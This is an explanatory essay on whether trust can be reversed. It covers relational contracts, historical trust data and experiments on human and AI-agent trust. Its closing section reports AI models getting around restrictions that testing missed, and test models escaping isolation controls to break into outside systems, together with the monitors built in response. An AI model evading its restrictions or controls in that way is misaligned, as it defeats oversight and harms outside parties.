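Firms offer better evidence about particular partners, because researchers can see what each side delivered. Kenyan rose exporters sell some of their flowers through auctions in the Netherlands and the rest directly to foreign buyers, under informal agreements that courts are unlikely to enforce. In *The Value of Relationships*, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) used the auction prices to estimate how much an exporter valued a buyer. If an exporter still delivers to the buyer when the auction price is above the agreed price, the relationship must be worth at least the extra profit she could have made at auction. By this measure, older relationships were worth more.

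After Kenya's disputed election of December 2007, violence kept workers away from many farms, and exporters could not fill all their orders. They delivered most reliably to buyers they had known for a moderate time, and less reliably to new and very long-standing ones. Macchiavello and Morjaria attribute this to reputation. An exporter has little to lose with a new buyer, while a long-standing buyer already knows that she is reliable and won't conclude much from one bad month. She has the most reason to prove herself to the buyers in between. Old relationships were valuable and could withstand a shortfall, but the buyers' trust did not get them the best service.

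Survivorship may also explain a link between a relationship's age and its value, since weak relationships tend to end early and few become old. Suppose half of all new relationships are fragile, with a 40% chance of ending each year, the other half are sturdy, with a 5% chance, and none of them changes over time.

| Age of relationship | Share that are fragile | Chance of ending within a year |
|---|---|---|
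| New | 50% | 22.5% |
| 5 years | 9% | 8.2% |
| 10 years | 1% | 5.3% |

Nobody in the example becomes more trusting, but the risk of a break-up falls by three quarters over ten years, so an observer might conclude that time builds trust. To test whether time builds trust, a researcher has to follow the same relationships from their start and count the ones that fail. The Kenyan exporters' behaviour during the violence is useful evidence because their oldest relationships were not the most reliable, and survivorship alone would probably have made them so.

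In the theory of relational contracts, as in the grim-trigger example, past cooperation has no direct effect. According to Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023), in *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts*, two parties can keep an informal agreement alive if

δ × (joint future value if both perform − joint future value after a breach) ≥ joint gain from a breach now.

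Twenty good years help only if they have raised the future value on the left, for instance because the partners have learned to work together. A better outside offer lowers the left side, and a larger temptation raises the right. Fahn and colleagues also point out that after a breach the partners can stay together on terms that leave the offender with no more than he could get elsewhere. A partnership that survives a breach may therefore have survived because the offender accepted such terms.

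The field evidence is broadly consistent with this. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) cites a study of Vietnamese firms in which suppliers let buyers pay later when few similar suppliers were nearby, which made it harder for a buyer to cheat one supplier and switch to another. It also cites research that found 98 nationalisations of foreign-owned oil assets in 42 countries between 1960 and 2006. Governments were more likely to seize the assets when oil prices were high. Whatever trust a company had built with its host country often did not prevent seizure once breaking the agreement paid more.

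### Practices that competitors cannot copy

Cooperation inside a firm can be very hard to reproduce elsewhere, which makes it look permanent. Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord to report a problem, which may stop the whole line. There are more than 300 books about Toyota, yet many rival car makers struggled for years to imitate its methods.

Gibbons and Henderson attribute this to two problems. The first is credibility, because workers have to believe the company won't punish them for pulling the cord or use their suggestions to cut jobs. The second is clarity, because workers and supervisors have to agree on which problems justify stopping the line and what should happen to someone who stops it by mistake. A rival can easily buy cords, but its staff still have to work these questions out together. Chassang's model of routines has a similar feature.

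However, these practices do not always last. Gibbons and Henderson admit that Toyota and their other leading examples are all successes, so they add two relationships that ran into trouble.

For decades, Lincoln Electric, a welding company in Cleveland, had paid its workers a discretionary bonus that was on average about as large as their piece-rate pay. Then its new foreign operations lost so much money that the company as a whole made a loss, even though its Cleveland operations had record earnings. Nobody had needed to decide before whether a fair bonus depended on Cleveland's profits or the whole company's. Management based the bonus on Cleveland's profits and borrowed money to pay it.

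A similar question arose at CS First Boston, an American investment bank that the Swiss bank Credit Suisse had taken over. The American bankers thought their bonuses should match those at rival banks, while the Swiss thought bonuses should depend on the bank's own performance. For two years all investment banks did about equally badly, so both principles led to the same bonuses. In the third year the bank did better than before but worse than its rivals. Credit Suisse paid less than the rivals did, and many prominent bankers left.

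The bankers learned nothing from two years of apparent cooperation about how their owners would behave in the third year. A record of cooperation helps predict how partners will act in a disagreement only if they have already faced a situation where they would have acted differently from each other.

### The order in which institutions arrive

Each side at CS First Boston had carried over a habit from its own industry. *Choosing a future based on the past* (Bednar, Jones-Rooy and Page, 2015) models how such habits spill over from one institution to the next, representing institutions as repeated games. Simulated players learn a first game, start a second with the strategy they already know, and gradually learn what works in the new game.

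Two of their games show why the order can matter. In the Knife Edge game, two players who both cooperate get 8 each per round. They average the same if they take turns, with one getting 14 and the other 2. In the Alternation game, players who both cooperate get only 2 each, while players who take turns average 4, with one getting 10 and the other −2.

Suppose one community starts with the Knife Edge game, learns to cooperate in every round, and keeps doing so in the Alternation game. Its members get 8 in Knife Edge and 2 in Alternation. Another community starts with Alternation, learns to take turns, and carries that habit into Knife Edge. Its members get 4 in Alternation and 8 in Knife Edge. Both communities now have the same two institutions, but the second earns twice as much from Alternation because it started with that game.

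How players behave in a new game can depend more on what they learned earlier than on how well they did. In the simulations, players who had learned to take turns were later more selfish in a stag hunt than players who had learned to be selfish. Bednar and colleagues also found less path dependence when institutions left the population with a variety of strategies than when they led everyone to learn the same strategy.

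The model describes one way an old institution could keep affecting people after it has gone, although the paper does not test it on historical data. But if one strategy in the new game is best whatever the other player does, and also gives the best joint result, the players learn it regardless of their past. A government or manager who can change the incentives enough can therefore remove the effect of history.

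### Long-built trust that fell

Pollsters have asked Americans since 1958 how often they trust the government in Washington to do what is right, producing one of the longest records of institutional trust. According to the Pew Research Center, which maintains the series, 77% answered "just about always" or "most of the time" in 1964. By 1980, about a quarter did. Trust recovered to above 40% in the mid-1980s, fell again, and briefly rose above half after the attacks of September 2001. In September 2025 it was 17%, among the lowest figures in the series.

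Many individuals must have lost trust that they had held for years. Each survey sampled different people, so some of the fall could have come from trusting citizens dying and distrustful ones growing up, but this can't explain all of it. People who reached adulthood after 1964 made up only about 40% of adults in 1980. Even if none of them trusted the government, trust among older adults must have fallen from around 77% to little more than 40%. The partial recoveries show that distrust was reversible too, at least for a while.

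Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow developed in stages. A 1972 agreement capped the number of missile launchers, and each side checked the other mainly by satellite. A 1987 treaty banned a whole class of missiles and let inspectors visit the other side's bases, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. A 1991 treaty limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads by its counting rules. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

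The stages did not protect the relationship. In 2019 the United States left the 1987 treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

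The missiles destroyed after 1987 stayed destroyed, much as in Lockwood and Thomas's model, but either government could build new ones. The treaties may also have involved little trust. The two sides checked each other more closely as the cuts deepened, which suggests that they cooperated because they could verify compliance. Their relationship resembled the cooperation in Axelrod's trenches more than a friendship, and neither side voluntarily gave up checking in half a century.

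### Whether distrust lasts longer than trust

These reversals show that repeated cooperation does not always make trust irreversible. The best historical studies still make it plausible that some differences in cooperation or trust last for generations, but they do not track those differences over time, so the differences may be slowly shrinking.

Distrust may not last longer than trust, although people often assume it does. Most studies of long persistence concern harmful events, as Guiso and colleagues note, but this may only reflect what researchers chose to study. Taken at face value, the Italian legacy of cooperation has lasted longer than the African legacy of distrust. The communes lost their independence more than 500 years ago, whereas the slave trade ended about a century before the 2005 survey. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared, because one was measured by counting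 associations and the other by asking people about trust.

The American series seems to support the idea more, because trust collapsed within 16 years and has not regained its old level in the 45 years since. But citizens have had new reasons for distrust in those 45 years, including wars, scandals and a financial crisis, so the low level does not show that they are still reacting to the 1960s and 1970s.

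A better argument for an asymmetry between trust and distrust applies to partners who are free to leave. A buyer who distrusts a supplier and stops ordering will never find out if he improves, whereas a buyer who trusts him keeps ordering and will usually notice eventually if the goods get worse. The asymmetry disappears when faults can be found only by checking and the trusting buyer has stopped checking, because then neither buyer learns anything. It is also weaker for citizens, who must keep dealing with their courts and police whether they trust them or not.

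## Experiments with AI partners

Experimenters, unlike historians, can decide when a machine partner fails, how badly, and which message it gives afterwards. This lets them test whether the order of events changes trust, and whether people respond to a machine's record as they would to a person's.

### A language model in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people at two British universities play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each. Of these, 180 knowingly played with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, and the other 54 played each other. The payoffs correspond to g = 0.54 and ℓ = 1.31. δ was 0.8, so games lasted five rounds on average. Cooperating was worth the risk for anyone who thought their partner was at least 27% likely to be cooperative.

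Without conversation, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. When they could chat with it before the first round of each game, they cooperated in 84%. Chatting before every round made no detectable further difference (85%).

The 49% is surprisingly low given how GPT-5.2 played. It cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, and without chat its moves mostly fitted tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects can expect 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of about four more, or 105 points, while a player who always cooperates can expect 150. Yet about 40% of the people in this group appeared to always defect. Some seem to have learned from their losses, since the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. Only the people could learn from one game to the next, because GPT-5.2 started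 each game with no memory of earlier ones.

Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation was enough because GPT-5.2 followed the rule it had stated and rarely defected first, so later conversations had little to repair. When cooperation broke down, the human had defected first in 82% to nearly 100% of cases, depending on the group.

The comparison is imperfect because the group without chat played in Birmingham, while both groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster. A different mix of students is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 percentage points. It could more easily explain why people who chatted before every round cooperated 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, since the pairs of people also played in Birmingham. That 8-point difference was only marginally significant, and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

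Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies best explained each group's moves, since we can't infer from a high rate of cooperation how people would have reacted to a betrayal. Among people who chatted only before the first round, an estimated 56% used grim trigger. Among those who chatted before every round, the estimate was 12%, and always cooperating was the most common strategy at 40%. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that most people who had a single conversation were willing to cooperate until the first defection, but not after it.

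These estimates rest on little evidence, however. Grim trigger and always cooperating differ only in rounds after a defection, and those made up about one round in six in both groups that chatted with GPT-5.2. People's behavior in those rounds also fits grim trigger poorly. Depending on the group, they punished defections in 32% to 72% of cases, for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. Without chat, GPT-5.2 played more like grim trigger than people did. It punished almost every time, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in roughly six cases out of ten it continued until the game ended.

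The experiment therefore shows that people and an AI system can cooperate a great deal when they rarely have anything to forgive, but not how durable that cooperation is.

### Algorithms that copy people or maximise profit

People may cooperate less with a machine even if it behaves as a person would. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,847 people online. Each person played ten repeated prisoner's dilemmas and was told what kind of opponent they would face. Some played other people. Others played an imitator, an algorithm that picked a human player at random for each game and copied what that player had done in similar situations. The rest played an optimiser, an algorithm that had learned to earn as much as possible against the imitator.

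At all three values of δ (0.4, 0.55 and 0.85), people cooperated most with other people, less with the imitator and least with the optimiser. The imitator played much as people do, so people probably cooperated less with it because they knew it was a machine.

People had some reason to be cautious with the optimiser, because it learned to open with defection at the two lower values of δ and with cooperation only at 0.85. This fits risk dominance, which with these payoffs favours cooperation only when δ is above 0.58, although nobody had programmed that rule into the optimiser. Even at 0.85, people cooperated with it less than they did with each other.

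People may cooperate less with an AI without trusting it less. The experimenters kept the algorithms' winnings, so defecting against an algorithm took no money from another player. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. If trust depends on what we expect of the other party, those people trusted the AI as much as they trusted a person but were less willing to treat it well.

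The two experiments tested different conditions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether people cooperate less with machines. Anwar and Georgalos compared human and AI partners only when people could chat before every round, while Blonski and colleagues included no chat stage. GPT-5.2 was also far more cooperative than the optimiser was at low δ.

### Early errors and late errors

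An AI system that gives advice usually breaches trust by making a mistake, not by deliberately defecting. If first impressions determine later trust, an early mistake should do more lasting harm than the same mistake made later.

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 364 people on how the timing of an AI system's mistake affects trust. Each person played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children, and watched an AI system classify 14 images. The system flagged one harmless image as dangerous, except in the groups that saw no errors. The mistake was severe or mild, and it came first, last or somewhere in between. At the end, people rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

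Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. Timing mattered much less when averaged across both kinds of mistake. Trust was 3.11 after a mistake on the first image and 3.01 after one on the last. In the military role, a severe mistake at the end lowered trust by 0.85 compared with no mistake. In the social media role, the drop was 0.55 and not statistically significant, but each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

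This is some evidence that late errors do more harm, but not that the harm lasts longer. When people gave their ratings, those who had seen an early mistake had also seen 13 correct answers after it, while those who had seen a late one had seen none. Gradually giving old results less weight would be enough to produce this difference. The user from the earlier calculation, who multiplies the weight of past results by 0.95 each time a new one comes in, would put the system's success rate after 14 images at 0.876 if the mistake came first and at 0.837 if it came last. After 14 more correct answers, the gap would shrink from 0.040 to 0.014. To measure lasting harm, Freel and colleagues would have had to ask people again after the system had done more work.

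Earlier studies have produced conflicting results on whether early or late failures damage trust more. Freel and colleagues cite one in which a robot's failure at the end of a task reduced trust more than a failure at the beginning or in the middle. They also cite work by Rossi and colleagues in which severe errors did more damage at the beginning than at the end.

Comments from Freel and colleagues' participants suggest the stakes may matter. In the social media role, several people who saw a severe mistake on the first image wrote that their opinion improved as the system got later images right. People in the military role tended to remain wary. One dismissed the 13 correct answers because the system was "capable of making substantial mistakes". This person took the mistake as evidence of what kind of system it was, and later successes could not change that view.

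In another study that Freel and colleagues cite, people also kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a grave error, in this case a simulated catastrophic failure. Their trust may have been irreversible, but people might also keep using a monitor they no longer trust if they can't watch the engine themselves.

### Apologies and explanations

Two experiments with robots measured trust several times during a session, so they show how much of it returned after a failure.

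In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people built a small wall of foam bricks with help from a four-legged robot. In one task the robot delivered bricks, and in the other it reported how many were left in storage. In each task it first succeeded and then failed. After the failure it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

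In *Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No**, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate.

Halfway through the game, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds because it was leading someone out of the building, but the player could not see this. It told half of the players only "I'm busy" and told the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first. Players rated their trust at nine points in the game on a scale from 1 to 10, while Naderi and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100.

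| Experiment | People | Before failure | Just after | Later | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naderi and colleagues, delivery, apology | 30 | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Naderi and colleagues, counting, apology | 30 | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |
| Webb and colleagues, "I'm busy" | 19 | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| Webb and colleagues, explanation | 19 | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

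The two experiments' percentages are not directly comparable. Naderi and colleagues took their later measurement right after the apology, before the robot had done any more work, whereas Webb and colleagues took theirs at the end of the game, after the robot had gone back to helping.

We also can't tell how much the apology contributed, because every participant received it and some trust might have returned anyway. After the apology, people mainly saw the robot as friendlier and more communicative, while their view of its competence recovered only in part. That partial recovery is reasonable, since an apology is no evidence that the robot will do better next time. If the robot is still just as likely to fail, any trust the apology restores could be a mistake.

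The explanation in the firefighting game did not reduce the initial loss of trust, which was more than 3 points in both groups. By the end, though, the group that received it rated the robot significantly higher. The results were less impressive on a longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game. On its scale, trust fell by 5.8 points with the explanation and by 6.4 without it. Webb and colleagues point out that only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two are too close to be real evidence of a difference.

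The explanation may have worked by persuading players that no breach had occurred. A teammate that leaves to rescue someone is still doing its job. If so, the experiment shows that people can correct a misunderstanding, which is easier than forgiving a real failure. Players also could not check the explanation, so a false one might have worked equally well until they discovered it was false. Schweitzer and colleagues found that, among people, deception makes a breach harder to repair.

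Repeated failures seem harder to overcome. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot violated trust several times and then tried apologies, denials, promises or explanations. None fully restored trust, although the next violation may have come before trust had time to recover.

### Beliefs that stay where they are

When average trust changes slowly, everyone may be changing their mind a little, or a few people may be changing theirs a lot. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by reanalysing an experiment with 240 people. Each person did 30 tasks with an AI system, ten each in grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every task, they learned whether the AI had been right and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future.

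Overall, reports moved about half as far as Bayes' rule implied (a slope of 0.494 in a statistical comparison), but 67.3% of the 7,200 reports did not move at all. Among those that did, the slope was 0.949, close to a full Bayesian update. Leaving out the unchanged reports is bound to raise the slope, so Biswas and colleagues treat the higher figure as a description of the data and do not claim that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn.

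When an AI system that a firm relies on makes an error, the average change in reviewers' caution may look the same whether every reviewer becomes slightly more careful or a few react fully and most ignore the error. The whole team gradually adjusts in the first case, but in the second most of the team is as exposed to errors as before.

A person's belief can change even when her report does not, however. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70% of the time and holds this view as firmly as if she had already seen ten results. By Bayes' rule, one success should raise her estimate to 72.7% and one failure should lower it to 63.6%. If she rounds to the nearest ten, she will still report 70% after the success, but she will report 60% after the failure, a drop of 10 points when her estimate fell by only 6.4.

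Rounding is probably not the whole explanation. People whose reports never changed over all 30 tasks started about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy and were still that far off at the end of each set of tasks. The others started roughly as far off but ended about 21 points away. Both groups saw equally surprising feedback. Those who never changed their reports may have failed to learn from it or stopped bothering to adjust the slider.

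People were more likely to change their reports when the result was further from what they expected. This makes trust easier to reverse, because someone who is 90% confident in an AI system is much more surprised by a failure than by a success. But when results were equally surprising, people with more confidence in the AI were less likely to change their reports. Ten tasks per area are too few to tell whether someone who ignores ordinary errors would also ignore a long series of them.

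### AI agents that pay to check a teammate

None of these experiments let people show trust by buying fewer checks. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) used this measure, but with AI systems as the trusting party. Four agents play a series of games where they must work out a four-part password. Each knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles. In each round, an agent can pay one of its four coins to see and solve another agent's puzzle, propose a password, or pass. A correct password frees all surviving agents, who keep their remaining coins, while a wrong one eliminates the agent that proposed it. If no agent proposes a password, the game eliminates one at random.

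The same language model controls three of the agents. The fourth, D, follows a script that sets when it answers wrongly. The other agents never see D's answer directly, so they have to infer a mistake from a conflict between answers or from the death of an agent that proposed a password.

Some models check more than others whatever their teammates do, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. If the model checked less than that version, Chen counted the difference as trust. The table gives the average number of checks per game.

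| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With reliable teammates, the first four models reduced their checking by 58% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash never formed trust by this measure, since it checked almost as often as it did without memory. It also did badly in the game. In the runs where D sometimes failed, 99% of its agents' deaths occurred because nobody had proposed a password. A good record therefore creates trust only if the trusting party makes use of it.

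After D made a single mistake in the first game, Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking about as much as it did without memory, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked no more than if D had never failed.

Chen also had D fail after trust had formed. When D was right for three games and then wrong in the next two, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when D never failed, and Sonnet averaged 2.87, compared with 2.20. These models' trust was reversible, although in most models checking did not return to its lowest level within the 11 games of a run.

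### Why two failures in a row left more suspicion

The number of checks does not show whom the agents were checking, so Chen also measured the share aimed at D's puzzle. If the agents checked all four puzzles equally, this share would be 0.25. These are the results for the two Claude models, counting only the games in which D was right:

| Games in which D was wrong | Sonnet, checks per game | Sonnet, share aimed at D | Opus, checks per game | Opus, share aimed at D |
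|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | 0.240 | 1.33 | 0.123 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 0.247 | 2.11 | 0.246 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.13 | 0.573 | 2.23 | 0.527 |
| 1 and 5 | 2.11 | 0.237 | 2.27 | 0.368 |
| 4 and 5 | 2.87 | 0.388 | 2.51 | 0.274 |

After two failures in a row at the start, Sonnet aimed 57.3% of its checks at D. When the two failures came in games 1 and 5 instead, the share was 23.7%. Sonnet made about the same number of checks in both cases, but it checked D about 1.2 times per game after the adjacent failures and 0.5 times after the separated ones.

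Counting successes and failures cannot explain this. After game 5, D has given three right answers and two wrong ones in both cases, so the formula from the earlier calculation puts D's success rate at 4/7 in each. The two estimates stay equal from then on.

Chen attributes this to the written summary that the agents carry from one game to the next. Two failures in a row are easily summarized as D being unreliable, while two isolated failures form a less clear pattern. This is plausible, but Chen did not test it by changing only the summaries. The adjacent failures also came at the very beginning, before D had given a right answer, so Sonnet may have been responding to the bad start as much as to the run of failures.

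The runs with failures in games 4 and 5 help to separate these explanations, although their averages include three games before anything went wrong. In games 9 to 11, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D after these later failures, compared with 55% after failures in games 1 and 2. The early failures left more suspicion even though they were further in the past. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a bad start can do more lasting harm to trust than later failures.

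GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern. In the last three games, GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at D after the later failures and 82% after the early ones, while Gemini aimed 43% and 21%. Chen suggests that a failure damages these models' trust more if it breaks an established record. But the models also had three fewer games to recover from the later failures, which could explain some of the difference.

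All these comparisons use ten runs for each model and pattern of failures, so some of the variation may be chance. For example, Sonnet aimed a smaller share of its checks at D after three failures at the start (0.448) than after two. Together, these results and the studies of people do not support a general rule that early errors do more lasting harm than late ones.

### Whether measures of trust agree

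Asking a language model whether it trusts its partner would be much easier than counting its checks. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues compared three measures of trust in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, all now old models. They gave each model a questionnaire designed for people in close relationships, had it play investment games, and tested how easily its partner could persuade it to change its answers. Before the tests, they tried to build trust through friendly conversation, a prewritten dialogue or an instruction describing an existing relationship.

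Three exchanges of small talk made GPT-4o report much more faith in its partner. Every method of building trust also made the models easier to persuade, even when the arguments stayed the same. But models that reported more trust did not reliably act on it. Correlations between stated trust and the behavioural measures ranged from weak to strongly negative.

Part of the disagreement may come from how Buyl and colleagues scored the answers. They scored each answer by how much it changed from the one the model gave without any attempt to build trust, so a model that already gave the most trusting answer could only score zero or lower. Even so, the result is a good reason not to accept a model's own description of its trust, just as survey answers were a poor guide to how trusting people were in Glaeser and colleagues' experiments.

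A model's predictions about others can also differ from how it plays. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) showed 20 models the results of five trust games and asked what share of the money the second player would return in the next game. They used each model's answer to generate five new results, showed these to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. By the end, GPT-5.2 predicted that players would return less than the 37% that people return on average. Yet it cooperated on the first move in nearly every game against Anwar and Georgalos's subjects. These are different tasks, and neither measures how often GPT-5.2 would pay to check a partner.

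### Short sessions and memories that others control

Most of these experiments were even shorter than those between people. Freel and colleagues' experiment took about 14 minutes, the firefighting game about 20, and the sessions with GPT-5.2 less than 40. Only Naderi and colleagues' experiment lasted as long as two hours. If trust takes months to become fixed, all of these experiments were too short to detect it.

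The stakes were also low. In the games with GPT-5.2, a cooperator whose partner defected lost 30 points, worth £2.40. Since only one of the seven games counted for payment, the expected loss was about 34 pence. Freel and colleagues' participants received the same pay however well the classifier performed, and players of the firefighting game were in no physical danger. A participant who says that a severe military error destroyed her trust may be describing how she thinks an operator should react.

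The robot experiments and the image classification study relied mainly on such ratings, so they don't show whether a player who rated the robot 7.89 after its explanation would have watched it as little as before.

The main limit for AI agents is that their memory contains only what someone has given them. Yan and colleagues started their chains with return rates from 10% to 90%, but for each model the starting point usually stopped mattering within 20 repetitions. The design made this likely because the model saw only the five latest results.

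Chen's agents carried a summary from game to game, and without it the same models checked far more. Anyone who can delete that summary can end the trust it supports, even if the teammate has never failed. They could also copy it to an agent that has never worked with the teammate, and that agent would then start with trust based on another agent's experience.

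## How trust in deployed AI systems has grown and been withdrawn

Experiments with AI partners rarely last longer than an hour or two, but many programmers have now used AI agents in their daily work for months. Evidence about this longer use comes from logs of what users do, surveys of what they think, and occasional announcements by companies that they have suspended a system or brought it back. Of these, only the logs directly measure how much people check the agents' work.

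### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to approve each action by default, but they can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to steadily growing trust.

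Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%.

Part of this is a change in how users oversee the agent. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse a bad action before it happens, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in as it works. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have not necessarily given up oversight. But an interruption shows only that the user was paying attention at that moment. In the other 91% of turns, she may have watched closely and seen nothing wrong, or she may not have been watching. The logs also don't record whether she tested the code afterwards. Users clearly check less in advance as they gain experience, but the total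 amount of checking they do may or may not fall.

The two kinds of oversight are not interchangeable, because an interruption may come too late. Interrupting an agent works well when the user can undo the damage. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public programming interface, such as sending an email to a customer, are irreversible, but at that rate an agent would still take about eight irreversible actions in every 1,000.

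Selection may explain some of the rise in automatic approval. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been unusually willing to delegate from the start. Anthropic also notes that some people may simply be changing a default they dislike, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

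People would also have good reason to supervise an agent less if it had improved. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

These figures don't show whether trust is reversible. To find out, Anthropic would have to follow individual users who had turned on automatic approval and measure how many turned it off after the agent did something harmful, and how long they left it off.

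### More use, less stated trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in its 2025 annual survey that programmers' adoption of AI tools was still rising while their trust in them was falling (*Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI*, 2025). This suggests that use alone does not build trust. The first two rows below come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* (2025) and the third from The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

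| Share of respondents | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust it | 31% | 46% |

Different volunteers answer each year, so a change in who took part could account for some of the shift.

The 2026 survey, with about 30,900 responses, asked about trust under particular conditions, so its results can't show whether trust has recovered. According to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026), 65.9% of those who answered the question on use had coding assistants or agents. Almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, but only 6.6% trust it with important decisions. Trust that depends on easy verification is close to that of the engineer who tests every line, who relies on AI but is not very willing to be exposed to its mistakes.

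How much people say they trust AI is again a poor guide to how much they check its work. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. As @IT reported in *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. So at least 48% sometimes skipped the check despite lacking full trust. Effort may be one reason, since 38% found AI-generated code harder to review than code written by people. Sonar profits from concern about unchecked code, but its figures suggest that a skipped check is not always a sign of trust.

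Reliance can grow while trust falls because a tool does not have to be very reliable to be useful. Suppose a programmer needs 40 minutes to write a function herself. Asking an agent for it and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and if the result is wrong, she starts again by hand. If she thinks the agent succeeds 90% of the time, she expects to spend 24 minutes. If she lowers that estimate to 60%, she expects to spend 36 minutes and still uses the agent. She stops only when her estimate falls below 50%.

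Competition can also keep people using a tool. One software engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) finds working with AI less fulfilling but fears falling behind without it. Adoption figures are therefore weak evidence of trust. The surveys are also evidence against the idea that repeated use steadily increases trust, although they don't track the same people over time.

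### Access withdrawn and restored

AI developers have withdrawn trust from their systems quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring. The model sometimes got around restrictions that earlier models had stayed within, in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed, so the company paused access.

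OpenAI then turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something forbidden. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it rated the ones they missed as low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

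The staff regained access to the model, but OpenAI trusted it less than before and monitored it more closely. This resembles hysteresis, because the safeguards that had once been enough for access were no longer enough to restore it. But OpenAI had a good reason to require new safeguards, because it had learned that the old ones did not work. It has since adjusted the new ones to reduce needless interruptions.

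Several weeks of good behaviour under close monitoring are also limited evidence of how a system will behave in other settings. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI models with fewer safeguards than its public products got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The following month, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training. Nolan reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Anthropic had temporarily halted some of its own training after similar incidents.

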